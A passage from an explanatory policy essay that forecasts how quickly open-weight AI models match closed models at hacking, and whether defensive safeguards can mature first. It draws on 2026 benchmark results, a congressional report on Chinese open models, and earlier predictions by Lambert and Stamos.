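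Lambert expected cost to limit misuse. He guessed that a model like Mythos might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 high-end chips, at roughly $10,000 a day. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many, and uses only 40 billion of them for each token. Lambert warned that his figures were rough guesses, but the cost barrier still turned out lower than he suggested. The lag was also near or below the bottom of his range.

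His point about other countries is stronger. Chinese developers made all the open models that figured most in the 2026 debate about hacking, so an American ban on publishing weights would have stopped American competitors without delaying any of those models. Just Security makes a similar argument, that ending American work on open models would mostly send the rest of the world to Chinese ones. This is a good argument against a ban by one country, but a much weaker one against testing models before publication or waiting a few weeks, which even a Chinese company has now done voluntarily.

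Lambert concedes that hacking might be a "red line" for publishing weights. He wants researchers to measure whether open models are keeping up at hacking, and governments to monitor and perhaps regulate that skill instead of restricting open models in general. This seems the most workable version of his position, although hacking ability comes largely from programming ability, which makes it hard to regulate separately.

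US policymakers have been considering broader restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad limits on open models, according to Lawfare. On 20 November two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of an investigation into Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026).

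The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee found in their report that Chinese open-weight models were already in wide use across the American economy and often hard to track. Companies chose them because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best models, and no American open model could compete. The committees' chairmen compare this to the spread of Huawei and ZTE telephone equipment, which small carriers kept buying for years after Congress warned against it in 2012. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the chairmen named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and warned that removing the models later would take years and cost billions of dollars.

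The chairmen's recommendations are mainly about dependence on China, and most would do little to delay access. Barring Chinese models from federal contracts wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading one. The chairmen also want better American open models, which would reduce dependence but give the public more capable weights to download. They also call for penalties on companies that extract capabilities from American models. These penalties are more likely to delay access, if distillation matters as much as the chairmen believe.

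### Who else has to wait?

A delay that applies to everyone also holds up people with good uses for the model. A software maintainer outside a managed access programme can't use the new model to find flaws that attackers may later find with an open one. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. The delay also slows safety researchers who need the weights.

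Poorer countries have fewer alternatives while they wait for access. Most governments and universities can't afford to build a frontier model, and many can't rely entirely on expensive closed ones. They also risk losing access to an American service overnight, as users of Fable 5 did in June.

These losses grow with every month of delay, while the benefit depends on what defenders finish in that time. If a hospital needs three more months to replace vulnerable equipment, a three-month delay protects it from attacks that use the new model. If it needs three years, the same delay leaves it exposed for 33 months instead of 36, and everyone else has still gone without the model for three months. A developer can reduce the losses by offering the model through filtered accounts and giving vetted defenders fuller access while withholding the weights.

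## How should one forecast the order for the next capability?

A forecaster can estimate how long mass access will take and how long a mature safeguard will take, then work out how often the safeguard comes first. With a buffer like those measured for hacking in 2026, a safeguard that typically takes 18 months comes first only about one time in eight. The procedure has five steps:

1. Define the capability by a threshold that anyone can check, and name the rung of access.
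2. Estimate the adaptation buffer from measured lags.
3. Estimate the time to a mature safeguard from past cases.
4. Compute the chance that the safeguard comes first.
5. List the signs that would change the estimate.

### Choosing a threshold

A forecast needs a clearer threshold than "dangerous at hacking", which people could argue about for years. One option is to use AISI's simulated network Zero Energy, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run with their safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. One could ask when an open-weight model will first solve Zero Energy, unaided, in at least half its runs. The relevant rung of access is rented hardware, where no provider's controls apply. Kimi K3.1 Pro didn't complete the hardest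 network in AISI's December tests, so this hasn't happened yet.

The safeguard also needs a threshold, such as "nine in ten hospitals withstand a test attack of this difficulty", because a forecaster can't put a date on "better hospital security".

### Estimating the two waits

Measured lags are four to seven months for hacking and up to ten months in private tests of general ability. The example therefore uses a buffer of four to ten months, with every length in that range equally likely. Researchers usually measure these lags from a closed model's release, so the count should start from Astra's release in September 2026, not from AISI's report on 1 December. An open-weight equivalent would then appear between January and July 2027.

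Forecasting a capability that no model has shown yet is much harder. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. An eightfold improvement takes 24 months at the first rate and 14 at the second, a difference of about ten months, which is as long as the longest buffer in the example.

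Estimates of the time to a mature safeguard have to include capabilities that still lack one, because averaging only the finished cases gives too short a time. Face-swapping software, for example, has been public since January 2018 and still has no mature safeguard, so it counts as "nearly nine years so far".

The example assumes a median delay of 18 months, half the shortest delay among the historical cases, which was for the rules on genetic engineering. This is probably optimistic. Software repairs can spread faster than laws, but IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* notes that many systems stay unpatched for months or years.

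Delays can't be negative and are sometimes very long, so a *lognormal* distribution suits them, meaning that the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve. In the example, the standard deviation of that curve, σ, is 0.8, so about two thirds of delays fall between 8 and 40 months.

### Computing the chance

All these inputs are illustrative. If the buffer lasts exactly *b* months, the chance that the safeguard is ready in time is

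*P*(*b*) = Φ((ln *b* − ln 18) / 0.8)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For a seven-month buffer, the bracket comes to (1.95 − 2.89) / 0.8 ≈ −1.18, and Φ(−1.18) ≈ 0.12. The other lengths work the same way:

| Buffer in months | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the safeguard comes first | 3.0% | 5.5% | 8.5% | 11.9% | 15.5% | 19.3% | 23.1% |

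The average over the whole range is about 12 per cent. Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Chance that the safeguard comes first |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Buffer fixed at 7 months | 12% |
| Buffer doubled, to 8–20 months | 37% |
| Median time to maturity halved, to 9 months | 37% |
| Median time to maturity doubled, to 36 months | 2% |
| Narrower spread (σ = 0.4) | 2% |
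| Wider spread (σ = 1.2) | 21% |
| Work on the safeguard starts 12 months before the first demonstration | 52% |

Doubling the buffer has the same effect as halving the time to maturity, because only the ratio between them matters. But the time to maturity is the more important input because it is much less certain. The measured lags differ by a factor of about two or three, while a safeguard may take anything from a few months to several decades. A forecaster should therefore mostly study the safeguard, even though the lag is easier to measure.

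In this example, starting a year early helps most and raises the chance to about even. This supports Toner's case for forecasting capabilities before any model has them.

### When AI speeds up the defence too

The calculation treats the two waits as independent, but faster AI progress could shorten both. It may bring open-weight equivalents sooner and help defenders find flaws and write repairs. If that progress cut both waits by a third, the chance would stay at 12 per cent.

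A positive correlation between the two waits would lower the odds that the safeguard comes first, even if neither wait became shorter on average. In the example, when the safeguard comes first, it is usually because the work went unusually fast and the buffer was long. That combination is rarer if fast work tends to coincide with short buffers. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two waits lowers the chance to about 8 per cent, and a correlation of −0.5 raises it to about 15 per cent.

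AI also speeds up some parts of defence, such as writing repairs, much more than others, such as installing them. Published repairs can even help attackers, as *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed with Firefox. For safeguards that depend on thousands of organisations changing what they do, it seems safer to assume that AI shortens the buffer more than it shortens the time defence takes.

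### How earlier forecasts did

In April 2026 Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor, who used to lead security at Facebook, said defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs (Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*). Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August, about 40 days before those six months would have ended in early October. On CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known flaws, Z.ai's model card lists scores of 84.5 per cent for GLM-5.3, 83.8 for Claude Fable 5 and 83.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. By that measure, Stamos slightly overestimated how long defenders had, though memorised code may have inflated the scores.

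Stamos added that every ransomware actor would then be able to find bugs and weaponise them. Epoch AI treats finding a flaw and building an exploit as separate capabilities, and GLM-5.3 was weaker at the second. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within the six-hour limit, while Fable 5 solved 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 293.

The result also depends on which closed model one compares GLM-5.3 with. Mythos Preview prompted Stamos's warning, and in Fasano and colleagues' tests GLM-5.3 built complete browser exploits about as often as Mythos Preview did. But in October *The Epoch Brief* put GLM-5.3 at 160 on Epoch's cyber index and Mythos Preview at 165, so by that measure six months was slightly too short.

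Nathan Lambert's April essay for Interconnects used a different starting date, putting the usual delay at 6 to 18 months from when a capability is available inside a closed lab. GLM-5.3's weights came out 4.7 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the delay falls within Lambert's range if Anthropic had the capability in-house by the end of February, only 38 days before the announcement. That is quite likely, since GPT-4 had finished training seven months before its release. With the same gap, the delay for Mythos Preview would be about 12 months, the middle of Lambert's range.

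A range that wide is likely to prove right, but it doesn't much help a defender, who can't see when the count begins. In February, *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) gave a more specific forecast, that the best open models would most likely stay 6 to 9 months behind the best closed ones. That was too long for general ability, where Epoch AI found an average lag of four months from January to May, but closer for hacking, where Barry found a lag of 6 to 7 months. Lambert also predicted that open models would stay closest in coding, and their strength there may explain why they kept up reasonably well at hacking.

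Anthropic also gave a range, expecting many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, according to SC Magazine UK's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. The first rivals arrived sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 162 on Epoch's cyber index in the same month as Mythos Preview. But nobody can properly judge the forecast's accuracy without knowing how many companies count as "many".

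Predictions of harm are even harder to score. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said in April that Mythos in criminal hands "would be an actual disaster". Some months later, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights. A burst of disclosures of critical flaws followed, which some called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous and doubted that "fine" was the right word. Neither he nor Wiblin had said in advance how much damage would prove them wrong.

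The five-step method would have done only moderately well in April. The best public figures now available on hacking put the lag in 2025 at 6 to 10 months, which would have implied an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and February 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, fits that range, but on Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 reached that level before the range began. GLM-5.3's early arrival is a good reason to start the range for the next capability at four months instead of six.

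### What could change the lag

Closed developers may keep their best models internal for longer. Axios reported in August that some American labs were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese labs pressed ahead. Competitors can't train on the answers of a model they can't use, so secrecy may delay a capability's open release. But it could also shorten the adaptation buffer, because outside defenders wouldn't know what was coming. If an open-weight developer then reached the same level independently, the first public demonstration and uncontrolled access could come on the same day.

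Rising training costs could also lengthen the lag. Lambert guessed in April that the leading closed models had 3 to 5 trillion parameters, compared with about 1 trillion for the largest open ones. If the next dangerous skill requires a much larger model, fewer open developers will be able to afford to train one. But hacking skill doesn't seem to depend only on size. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 solved 39 ExploitGym tasks, and further training alone raised that to 130 in GLM-5.3.

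Withholding open releases would help only if nearly every capable developer did it. Suppose four developers could each publish an equivalent model, and each independently had an even chance of withholding it. All four would withhold it only about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). The chance could be higher if they followed one another's example or a government restrained them all, as might happen.

Better distillation would also shorten the lag, though Lambert thinks distillation matters less now that models learn more from practice. Chinese labs build openly on one another's work, so a discovery at one can soon help the rest. If training costs fell far enough, by a hundredfold or more in Lambert's estimate, open models could overtake closed ones.

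Theft could end the buffer almost immediately, and Platformer noted that Mythos Preview made Anthropic's weights more tempting to steal. In the example, a 10 per cent chance that thieves publish the weights within a month lowers the safeguard's chance of being ready in time only from 12 to 11 per cent, because it would probably have been late anyway. Protecting weights improves the odds most when a safeguard is nearly ready.

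### Signs to watch for

| Sign | How to change the estimate |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model solves Zero Energy before January 2027 | Use a buffer of less than four months |
| Somebody publishes a leading closed model's weights | End the buffer on that day |
| Several leading open-weight developers stop publishing their best models | Lengthen the buffer |
| Hospitals and utilities install urgent fixes within days | Shorten the time to maturity |
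| New models keep finding many serious flaws in code that earlier models had checked | Lengthen the time to maturity |

The last sign could help settle a question that Stamos raised in April. He hoped that software contained a "huge but finite pool of flaws", so that defenders could eventually fix them all. His pessimistic alternative was that each new model would reveal kinds of flaw nobody had imagined. In that case, a safeguard that was mature against one generation of models might fail against the next, and the forecaster would have to make a new estimate for each generation.

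There is little evidence so far on whether the number of undiscovered flaws is shrinking. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, which Mythos Preview had already searched in the spring. That shows there were still flaws to find by August, but not whether fewer remained. A better test would run each new model on the same program, with all known flaws fixed, and count the serious flaws it finds.
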